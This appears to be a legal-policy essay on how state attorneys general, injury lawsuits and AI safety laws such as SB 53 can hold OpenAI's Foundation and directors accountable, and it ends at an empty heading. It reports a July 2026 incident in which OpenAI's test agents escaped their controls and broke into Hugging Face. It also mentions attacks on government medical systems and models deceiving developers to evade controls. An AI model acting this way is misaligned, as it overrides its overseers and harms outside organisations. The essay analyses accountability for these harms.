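Few attorneys general have taken a case against a large, unwilling nonprofit through a full trial. New York's case against the National Rifle Association (NRA) is the best recent example. The gun-rights group has held a New York charter since 1871. Letitia James, the state's attorney general, began investigating it in 2019 and sued in August 2020. She accused Wayne LaPierre, who had led it for about three decades, and other executives of spending its money on themselves and their associates. She asked the court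 to dissolve the NRA, among other remedies.

The NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas in January 2021 and said it would reincorporate there. A federal judge dismissed the bankruptcy that May because he found that the NRA was using it to gain an unfair advantage over New York's attorney general, Letitia James. In March 2022 the New York judge, Joel Cohen, dismissed her request to dissolve the NRA. He reasoned that the alleged wrongs had mainly hurt the NRA, its members and its donors, and that narrower remedies could address them.

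LaPierre announced his resignation just before the trial opened in January 2024. After six weeks, the jury held him liable for $5.4 million, of which he had already repaid about $1 million, and the former finance chief for $2 million. It also found that the NRA had mismanaged its charitable assets. In July Cohen barred LaPierre from paid work at the NRA for ten years but refused to appoint an outside monitor, which he thought would be disruptive and expensive. A final judgment in December added some governance reforms.

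James needed more than five years, from the start of her inquiry to the final judgment, to win some money, a ban and a modest reorganisation. Her case was also unusually strong, because jurors can understand private flights and invoices record what they cost. A case about a careless model release would depend on how a committee should have interpreted ambiguous test results, and the directors could argue that they honestly disagreed with the safety staff. Cohen declined to appoint a monitor even after a jury had found years of mismanagement, so another judge might be very reluctant to appoint one at an AI company.

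However, the most important change, LaPierre's departure, came before the verdict. The NRA's members also elect most of its directors, and candidates promising reform won seats in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has no members who could follow up a court case by electing new directors.

### The October 2025 agreements

The restructuring agreements give the two attorneys general more than their ordinary powers over charities. California's agreement is a memorandum between its Attorney General and OpenAI, Inc. (now the Foundation). Neither side can end it without the other's written consent, and both agree that the San Francisco Superior Court will settle disputes. Delaware's statement of no objection contains mostly the same commitments.

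The memorandum sets no penalties. If OpenAI breaks a commitment, Bonta has to sue to enforce it. He could also argue that he is free to object to the restructuring, because he agreed not to on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete. But few judges would undo the restructuring of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, is the only OpenAI entity that is a party to the memorandum, so California would probably have to reach the company through it.

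| Commitment | Who can enforce it | How |
|---|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | Attorneys general; the Foundation; probably some shareholders | Sue under the agreements; replace directors; sue over the company's charter |
| The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards or halt a release | The SSC; the Foundation; attorneys general | Order a halt; sue under the Foundation's contract with the company; sue the Foundation's directors |
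| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The Foundation; attorneys general | Use its special Class N stock; sue if the charity misuses or gives up its power |
| At least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board | Attorneys general | Ask a court to order compliance |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of certain major changes | Attorneys general | Sue to stop or undo a change |
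| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | Attorneys general | Ask a court to order publication |

The safety-only rule forbids directors to weigh investors' interests but does not forbid bad judgement, so an attorney general who wanted to enforce it would have to prove why the directors acted. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the attorneys general can, in principle, intervene if the SSC lets a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. That seems right, but if the committee simply misread the evidence, the courts' usual deference to directors would probably protect it.

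The SSC's exact powers are secret. The memorandum refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 and to a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI had to send California the contract and must send any important amendments. Bonta's office therefore knows, or can find out, which decisions need the committee's approval, but the public and most investors do not know.

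The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, but it shares the power to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, and every share carried one vote, the removal would need just over nine-tenths of the remaining votes. Investors are unlikely to reach that threshold often, but a director who annoyed all of them by delaying a popular model would have some reason to fear removal.

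The notice requirement covers a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the Foundation's special rights and a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general has 21 days to study the change and, if necessary, sue, but cannot vote on it. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense only to review these transactions. California's taxpayers would have to pay for experts to investigate a safety failure, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents from their controls in July 2026.

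OpenAI must also give California advance notice of important changes to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum does not require it to report safety incidents or say when the committee has delayed a model. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and directors on the charity's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. Nothing requires the SSC to attend, which is an odd omission, since it is the committee whose decisions matter most for safety.

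### The safety committee's first year

The best available evidence of what the SSC does is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in Elon Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. He said that, besides the two delays it had requested without resistance, the committee had often asked for more information before its final review, and that some of those requests had also delayed a model. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging but points out that nobody outside knows which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance may mean that the committee has real authority, or that it asks only for delays management can easily accept.

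In late 2025 the SSC had only four members, all part-time and apparently without staff of their own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, testified that the charity had no staff devoted to AI safety research. He called the charity a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research, so his words may not describe the charity's whole role in safety. But the SSC exists so that the charity can check whether the company is ensuring safety.

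The Foundation's directors could fix the staffing problem themselves. Under the memorandum, the company must lend the Foundation whatever staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. If the committee is short of help, that is most likely because the directors have not asked for it. Borrowed staff would be less independent, because they would expect to return to the company whose work they had been checking, but the Foundation can afford to hire its own staff instead.

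On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, to its board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements, counts two directors out of eleven who now sit only on the Foundation's board, and says this met the minimum "but just barely". The California memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's, rather than that a new director could be added. Delaware's summary calls only for two directors who serve on one board. Neither state seems to have objected. A new director with safety expertise is arguably better for safety than a banker who previously sat on both boards.

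OpenAI says the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, but has not said whether managers told the committee about the earlier warnings. If they did, the committee is now overseeing an inquiry into events it might have helped prevent. Otherwise, it needs to find out why managers didn't tell it.

The September pause is just as hard to interpret. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, "at a real competitive cost", but does not mention the SSC. If the committee demanded the pause, this was probably the most important thing it has done. If management acted alone, the pause is evidence that the company can restrain itself, but little evidence of whether the charity could restrain an unwilling company.

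### The critics' scorecard and the missing report

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance with each point of the agreements. It found OpenAI compliant where compliance is easy to see, such as on the location of its headquarters and the Foundation's power to appoint directors. It marked many other commitments "presumed compliant" because no published information suggested otherwise. It rated three potentially noncompliant: the safety-only rule, the duty to give the charity enough resources, and the promise that most of the company's directors would be independent.

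The first of these charges is the weakest, because the July break-in suggests that OpenAI was careless but does not prove that its directors put investors first. The complaint about resources is stronger, since OpenAI has no visible oversight staff. The worry about independence is fair, but the directors' interests may not breach the agreement. Altman is the only executive on the board, but several other directors have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Adam D'Angelo, who was on the SSC in late 2025, owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. The agreement lets the company's own board decide whether such interests compromise a director, so most of these directors probably still count as independent.

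OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could have answered some of these questions. Not For Private Gain wanted it to explain when the SSC had used its powers, what the SSC knew about the July incident and whether the Foundation's rights would survive a stock market listing. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the coalition expected the report around the first anniversary. OpenAI does not appear to have published it. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but gives no date, so OpenAI could claim to have until the end of 2026, though waiting that long would be a poor start for a requirement meant to keep the public informed.

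### From subpoenas to a lawsuit

State attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI before the break-in, mostly over harm to users. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the coalition subpoenaed the company in June 2026 for documents on subjects such as advertising, health data and children. Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman earlier that month, alleging that they knowingly released an unsafe product.

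The Hugging Face attack prompted a second round of state action. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the company's "complete lack of oversight". The subpoena defines OpenAI to include the Foundation and board members, so it reaches the people who were supposed to supervise the tests. Alabama has no special authority over a Delaware charity based in California, and it relied on its consumer protection law.

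Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of the month. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A spokesman told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

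Delaware followed about a month later. On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that the state's Department of Justice had served an investigative subpoena on the company. When the restructuring closed, Jennings had said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Delaware law governs the Foundation directors' duties, so she is well placed to ask what the SSC knew.

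California had gone further by mid-November. MediaPost, a trade publication, reported that Bonta had sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He is seeking money and an order to stop practices that he says break the state's unfair competition law. He blames the break-in on a culture that put rapid growth ahead of safety. He also cites other alleged attacks by the company's agents, including some on foreign government systems that held medical information.

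California's statute forbids unlawful, fraudulent or unfair business practices, and courts often judge unfairness by weighing a practice's harm against its usefulness. Bonta reportedly argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's tests may exceed the benefit. He does not have to prove what any director knew, and he may not have to identify a specific rule that prohibited the tests. A shareholder's oversight claim in Delaware would probably fail for lack of one.

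However, the suit as reported challenges the company's conduct, not that of its directors. It includes no reported claim under charity law, so a judge may decide whether OpenAI's testing was unfair without considering whether the SSC did its job. The civil penalties are also unlikely to deter anyone. The statute allows up to $2,500 per violation, and the agents took more than 17,000 actions in the attack. Even if a court counted each action as a violation, which is doubtful, the total would be about $43 million. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more. The evidence might too, because documents that emerge in this suit could support a later one against the Foundation's directors.

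### Compared with shareholders

An attorney general is better than a shareholder at finding out what happened and doesn't need the board's permission to sue. An attorney general also represents the public, and can sue over a dangerous release because it hurt the public or the charity's mission. A shareholder would have to show that the release hurt the corporation.

Shareholders put more regular pressure on directors than attorneys general do. Directors of an ordinary company face an election every year or so, and shareholders can vote against them merely because they seem unimpressive. An attorney general has to prove a breach of duty and persuade a judge to act, which puts little pressure on a director who is honest but mediocre.

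Staffing is another problem. A 2016 study by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute counted about 355 full-time staff nationwide in the state offices that oversee charities. Most of their work concerns fraud and missing paperwork, and there is little reason to expect them to know how to judge an AI evaluation. Delaware hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to review the restructuring, which suggests that an office can bring in experts for a single transaction. Doing so for every model release would be harder.

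Attorneys general also have political reasons to act or hold back. James had called the NRA a "terrorist organization" while running for office, and the NRA claimed that her lawsuit was revenge for its views. Cohen rejected that claim and the jury found substantial wrongdoing, but a charity might still distrust a supervisor who had made such a remark. For AI, excessive leniency is probably the greater danger. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in California alongside its promises on safety and charitable assets. An official who is proud of keeping a large employer may hesitate to antagonise it. Delaware earns much of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. Both offices would also have to admit some fault in their own agreements if they concluded that the Foundation's oversight had failed.

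So far this worry looks overstated, since both states have investigated and one has sued. But they acted after a break-in that made international headlines. A harder test is whether they would notice if the SSC approved a release on weak evidence and nothing went wrong for a year. A shareholder might not notice either, but one who did could vote against the directors at the next meeting.

Anthropic's directors face even less of this supervision. Anthropic is not a charity, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust seems to be enforceable mainly by the company and its stockholders. State attorneys general can investigate Anthropic as they would any other business, and California could bring much the same unfair competition suit against it. But they probably have no general authority to examine whether the trustees are serving humanity well.

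The attorneys general could make their supervision of OpenAI more like an annual shareholder vote without any new law. The memorandum already entitles California to regular meetings and to timely information about OpenAI's operations, and Bonta's office helps to set the agenda. At each meeting, the office could ask for a list of the models the SSC had reviewed, the delays it had requested, the incidents managers had reported to it and the staff it had available. OpenAI might resist putting some of this in writing. But directors who expected these questions every quarter would have a reason to prepare answers before anything went wrong.

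## Liability to injured people and under AI safety laws

People injured by an AI model can sue the developer in their own names and keep any damages they win, without owning shares or persuading an attorney general to act. The business judgment rule and exculpation clauses, which stop most shareholder suits, don't block these claims because they limit only what directors owe the corporation. How much such suits make a board more careful depends on how often victims win, how much the developer can pay and whose money it pays with.

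### What a victim has to prove

To win a negligence suit, a victim must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. OpenAI disputes most of these elements in the suits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for gun violence eight months earlier. The company closed the account without telling the police, and she opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

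Duty is probably the hardest element for these plaintiffs. American law doesn't usually require anyone to stop a stranger from hurting somebody else. California's best-known exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), where the state's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens. One plaintiff, a victim's husband, wants the court to apply a similar duty to OpenAI. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), the company and Sam Altman replied in November that neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. They also argue that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot.

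Duty would be easier to prove after an incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's own agents did the damage during a test the company was running, so a plaintiff would not have to show that OpenAI had a duty to control a third party. As developers let models act with less supervision, more of the harm may come from developers' own agents in this way.

A developer breaches its duty when it takes less care than a reasonable developer would, and it can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors are equally careless. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. They infer that courts can give weight to voluntary standards for managing AI risk.

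A developer's own conduct and documents can also help to prove a breach. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* summarises their case as alleging that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more time to find the model's faults by attacking it, because the company wanted to launch before a competitor. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, claim that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medication. Their complaint, quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, alleges that "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed." They point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models do not let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but give less force to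 the guidance on medical advice.

Both families also rely on product liability. The maker of a defective product can be liable for the injuries it causes even if the maker was careful. In California, a plaintiff can show a design defect by proving that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design's risks outweighed its benefits. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. Product liability helps victims who don't know how the company made its decisions, because they can argue about the model's behaviour instead of who approved it and why.

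OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is not a product. In the Tumbler Ridge suits it describes ChatGPT as a dynamic online service, and it made a similar argument in October about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). Courts have usually treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes, so the argument has some support in past decisions. It makes less sense for a model that a company designs, tests and distributes to hundreds of millions of people. The European Union's new product liability directive, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product.

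Victims can also sue for negligent design, which depends less on that label. A Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube on this theory in March 2026, but it awarded only $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. It would take thousands of similar verdicts to put much pressure on a company of Meta's size.

Causation is often the easiest element for a developer to attack. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI has blamed Adam Raine's death on his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI argues that the shooter's use of her account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three in the months before the attack, and that none of her messages mentioned the school. The plaintiffs also have to persuade a jury that the police would have prevented the shooting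 if OpenAI had called them the previous June. If a bank sued over a robbery committed with an AI model's help, the developer could argue that the robbers would otherwise have used a rival's model.

Even a victim who proves all this may not be able to recover her loss. Courts readily award damages for physical injury and damaged property, but they seldom let a business recover income it lost without suffering either. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when residents moved away from a huge gas leak outside Los Angeles. If a model helped criminals black out a city, a shop that lost a week's sales might recover nothing. The developer might therefore not be liable for a large share of the damage from a disaster, even if it could afford to pay.

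### Where the suits stand

No court appears to have ruled on the merits of the Raines' case. On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped it with eleven others for joint handling in San Francisco, over the Raines' objection. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all twelve until a trial judge took over. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). More families have sued since. Four suits filed on 14 October are likely to join the group, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

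The Tumbler Ridge litigation began with seven suits in April 2026, and thirty more followed on 2 September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits the next day on OpenAI's decision to withdraw from mediation. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss. By late November there were 41 suits, including claims by the province and the local school district. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing for 17 December on whether the cases should be heard in British Columbia instead. The choice of country affects how much OpenAI would have to pay if it lost, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at less than C$500,000 a person and American juries often award far more.

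The Florida State cases are also at an early stage. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 25 November 2026). OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, 2026).

These cases are slow. The Raines sued over a model that OpenAI withdrew from its consumer app in February 2026, and they were still waiting for a trial long afterwards. A board deciding whether to release a model next week has to guess what a jury might think several years later, when many of the directors may have left.

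### When an executive or director has to pay

A corporation's directors and officers are not liable for its wrongs merely because they hold office. An injured outsider has to show that the individual took part in the wrong, for instance by ordering or approving it. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore describe Altman's own actions in detail. After a man in Connecticut killed his mother and himself, her heirs alleged that Altman "personally overrode safety objections and rushed the product to market", as Fortune (2025) reported. If they can prove that, and not just that he was chief executive when the model came out, they have a plausible claim against him personally.

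The heirs' suit in state court also names Microsoft and twenty unnamed employees and investors. In a separate federal suit over the same deaths, Altman and some employees and investors are also defendants. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit in favour of the state one, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). He did not decide whether any defendant was liable. One of his reasons, Daily Journal reports, was that a claim for failure to warn depends on the specific risks the defendants knew about. This matters for individuals too, because an executive who knew that a model encouraged self-harm did not necessarily know that it might encourage murder.

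The newer Tumbler Ridge complaints also try to identify who decided what. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators thought the shooter posed a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. They also allege that Lehane and Altman approve such referrals. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. The dispute will probably depend on internal messages, which the plaintiffs can demand only if their cases survive OpenAI's motions.

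*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* links the claims against individuals in the Raine case to the McDonald's ruling on officers' duty to watch for problems. The link seems mistaken, because officers owe that duty to the corporation and so the Raines cannot sue for a breach of it. Their *First Amended Complaint* begins with claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, which any injured customer could bring against a manufacturer.

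Outside directors rarely take part in a company's wrongs so directly, but California's Supreme Court has held that they can be liable for failing to act. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman whose flat had been burgled put up outdoor lights because the grounds were dark. The directors of her homeowners' association, a nonprofit corporation, ordered her to take them down. She switched them off, and that night an intruder raped and robbed her. The court allowed her to sue the directors personally. Under its ruling, directors can be liable to an outsider if they knew or should have known of a danger under their control and carelessly failed to deal with it, and a prudent person who knew what they knew would have acted differently. The court also refused to let the directors use the business judgment rule as a defense to her claim.

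*Frances T.* gives the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reason to worry. They hear about dangerous models and can halt a release, so a lawyer could argue that a model was a danger under their control. They would reply that a part-time director may reasonably rely on the company's experts, and that an AI model used by millions of strangers has little in common with a dark path outside someone's home. A court might well agree. The case also concerned physical injury, and directors have much less reason to fear personal claims for financial losses such as Hugging Face's. Anthropic's trustees would be harder to hold liable because they can't stop a release.

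### What the AI safety statutes add

Several governments now impose duties on developers directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which has to cover models used extensively inside the company as well as released ones. Developers must also publish a report on each new model, and may not make materially false statements about its catastrophic risks. The statute protects employees who report such dangers, and the company must pass their reports to its officers and directors at least every quarter.

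New York's RAISE Act is similar in its final form. The legislature's original bill would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and reduced the fines. Neither statute therefore bars a board from releasing a model because it is too dangerous. However, a board that ignores its own framework breaks the law and gives shareholders a stronger oversight claim.

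The EU AI Act is stricter than SB 53. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The developer must assess and reduce that risk, and the European Commission can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
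| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft and report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Companies, not directors, pay these fines. A $1 million fine would do little to deter a developer that would lose $200 million by waiting. The European fine is large enough to matter, since a company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe $600 million.

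SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" narrowly, mostly covering events that involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would depend largely on whether the agents' conduct met that vague test.

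California's SB 813 relies on independent private bodies to check developers. An early version of the bill would have given developers that passed such a check a defence against injury suits. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for a similar bargain, in which developers would volunteer for private oversight under a heightened standard of care and, in return, victims could not sue them over users' misuse. Immunity would attract developers, but it would also prevent victims from suing them when criminals use a model to do enormous damage. The arrangement would also work badly if private certifiers competed for customers by being lenient, a danger Ball recognises and tries to guard against.

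SB 813 as signed protects an audited developer only if its final text kept an express defence for passing an audit. Without one, passing is only evidence of care. A jury could still find the developer negligent, just as it can find a carmaker negligent when a car that met every federal standard turns out to be dangerous. A critical audit report may also hurt the developer by helping a victim prove what the company knew.

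A single federal statute could override SB 53, SB 813, the RAISE Act and Illinois's AI safety law, SB 315. President Trump has pushed for such a statute, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Only Congress or a court, not an executive order, can override a state statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. A federal law that overrode the state safety statutes might still allow ordinary negligence suits, depending on how Congress wrote it.

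In the meantime, plaintiffs are suing under older state laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. According to Bernard and Hendrix, Iowa's suit adds a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Four nonprofits have also sued under California's unfair competition law, as the state's attorney general did. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI's company and the Foundation. The nonprofits want a court order instead of damages, and such an order could in principle stop dangerous conduct before it hurts anyone. But private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property themselves, so the nonprofits may struggle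 to show standing.

### When liability makes waiting worthwhile

Suppose a developer could delay a model for extra testing, which would cost the company $200 million in profit and cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The delay would prevent $250 million in expected harm (0.5% of $50 billion), which is more than it costs. On the reasoning of the tugboat case, a court that knew these figures would call it negligent to release the model without waiting. In practice, no board knows such probabilities so precisely.

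If the company had to pay for the whole disaster, it would also wait out of self-interest. But if it has only $20 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that, so the delay reduces its own expected loss by only $100 million, half of what the delay costs. Liability alone would not give it enough reason to wait. It would need $40 billion in assets for the reduction in its expected loss to equal the cost of the delay.

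Victims also lose some of the cases they deserve to win, which weakens the incentive further.

| What the company expects to pay if the disaster happens | What it saves by waiting | Is the $200 million delay worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| All $50 billion | $250 million | Yes |
| All $50 billion, but victims win only half the time | $125 million | No |
| $20 billion, because it has no more | $100 million | No |
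| $20 billion, and victims win only half the time | $50 million | No |

The largest developers could probably pay more than $20 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion when it listed, so on paper it could survive a $50 billion judgment, though its value might collapse if it caused a disaster. Limited assets matter more for smaller developers and for harms that could cost many trillions of dollars, such as an engineered pandemic. The chance that victims lose in court matters for developers of any size.

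Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making developers pay extra for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose the delay in the example would also cut the chance of a $100 million near miss from 10% to 5%. If the company with $20 billion had to pay $2 billion after each near miss, waiting would save it another $100 million and the delay would break even. The company could afford that payment, unlike the bill for the disaster. But $1.9 billion of it would be punitive damages, 19 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten times the harm or more will be constitutional. A jury would also need to judge how close the near miss came to disaster, using evidence that experts would dispute.

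### Whose money it is

An ordinary company's shareholders bear the cost of damages, and so do its directors if they own shares. A large judgment against Anthropic would cost its founders a great deal of money because they own about a tenth of the company.

The OpenAI Foundation's directors have no shares in the Foundation to lose. If a court ordered OpenAI's company to pay damages, the Foundation would bear 26% of the resulting fall in the company's value through its stake. People can also sue the Foundation directly, as the Raines and others have done. Any damages it paid would leave less money for grants, so the loss would fall partly on patients or researchers whom the grants would have helped and who had no say in the release. American courts once exempted charities from liability partly for this reason. California's courts rightly abandoned the exemption in 1951, because it left victims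 to bear the losses caused by charities' mistakes.

In the $20 billion example, the delay would cost the Foundation's stake $52 million and save it $26 million in expected damages. A board that looked only at the value of the endowment would therefore release the model. A board that sincerely counted harm to the public would wait, because the delay would prevent $250 million of expected harm. It would do so even if no court could make it pay, so liability adds little to its reasons. This weakens the case for relying on lawsuits in place of shareholders, because lawsuits may have the least effect on the directors who most need the pressure.

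However, the public's interests do not always favour delay. If the model would help doctors treat patients, the board should count what patients lose by waiting. A delay that cost users more than $250 million in expected benefits would be a mistake even for a board that ignored profit. Courts hear from people hurt by a release but almost never from people hurt by a delay, so liability can push a sincere board towards too much caution.

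### Insurance and indemnification

Directors seldom pay outsiders with their own money. A Delaware corporation may reimburse them for judgments and settlements in outsiders' suits if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the corporation, or at least not working against it. The liability insurance that companies buy for directors usually excludes claims for bodily injury, so a director sued over a death would depend more on the company's general liability policy or on the company's money.

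An insurer could in theory encourage safety, as a regulator would, by charging safer companies less. Suppose it covered $5 billion of losses on top of the company's own $20 billion. Waiting would reduce the insurer's expected payments by $25 million. If the insurer passed all of this on through a lower premium, the company would save $125 million by waiting instead of $100 million, which is still less than the delay would cost. If the premium ignored safety, insurance would weaken the incentive to prevent smaller accidents, because a fully insured company would save nothing by preventing them.

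Insurers know too little about AI disasters to price them well, and many are reluctant to try. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said that figure was too high. Even $300 million is less than 1% of the $50 billion in the example. A government can enlarge the pool of insurance, as the United States did for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available to it, which gets victims paid quickly. But the public bears any harm above that cap, as Kierans and colleagues observe.

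### Personal penalties

If companies can't pay enough and directors don't pay at all, a legislature could punish the individuals who make safety decisions. British banking regulators already do this. Each senior manager at a bank has written responsibilities and can be fined or banned for failing to take reasonable steps, and the bank may not pay the fine. In 2018 the regulators fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. American food law goes further. An executive who had the power to prevent food contamination can be convicted of a minor offence even if he didn't know about it.

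The amount of a penalty matters less than what triggers it. For example, an executive might get a $2 million bonus for launching on time and owe a $20 million fine if the model caused a disaster. Waiting would reduce her expected fine by only $100,000, because the disaster is so unlikely either way. A $5 million fine for skipping a required test would deter her much more. If regulators caught half of all skipped tests, she could expect to lose $2.5 million, more than her bonus. Regulators could also act before a catastrophe. This works only if a law says which tests are required, and SB 53 mostly leaves that to the developer.

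Personal penalties have serious drawbacks. Executives may avoid learning about risks if knowledge makes them liable, and a company may have a junior safety manager sign the documents that carry liability. Capable people may refuse to join a board, particularly a charity's board, if one bad judgement could ruin them. Penalties for risky releases would also make directors with no stake in the profits reluctant to approve anything uncertain, since they would be punished for a disaster but gain nothing from a success. These objections seem strong against fines for honest misjudgement but are much weaker against penalties for concealing test results, lying to a regulator or knowingly skipping a legally required test, because a director can avoid all of those without being able to predict what a model will do.

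## What a board risks by rejecting safety advice

Directors can reject a safety reviewer's advice, but they can't then claim that nobody warned them. Even if a court doubts that the reviewer was right, the report is evidence that the directors knew about a danger and that someone had proposed a way to reduce it. Non-binding advice can therefore still hurt a board in court, which gives directors a reason to take it seriously but also a reason to avoid asking for it.

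### One recommendation, three responses

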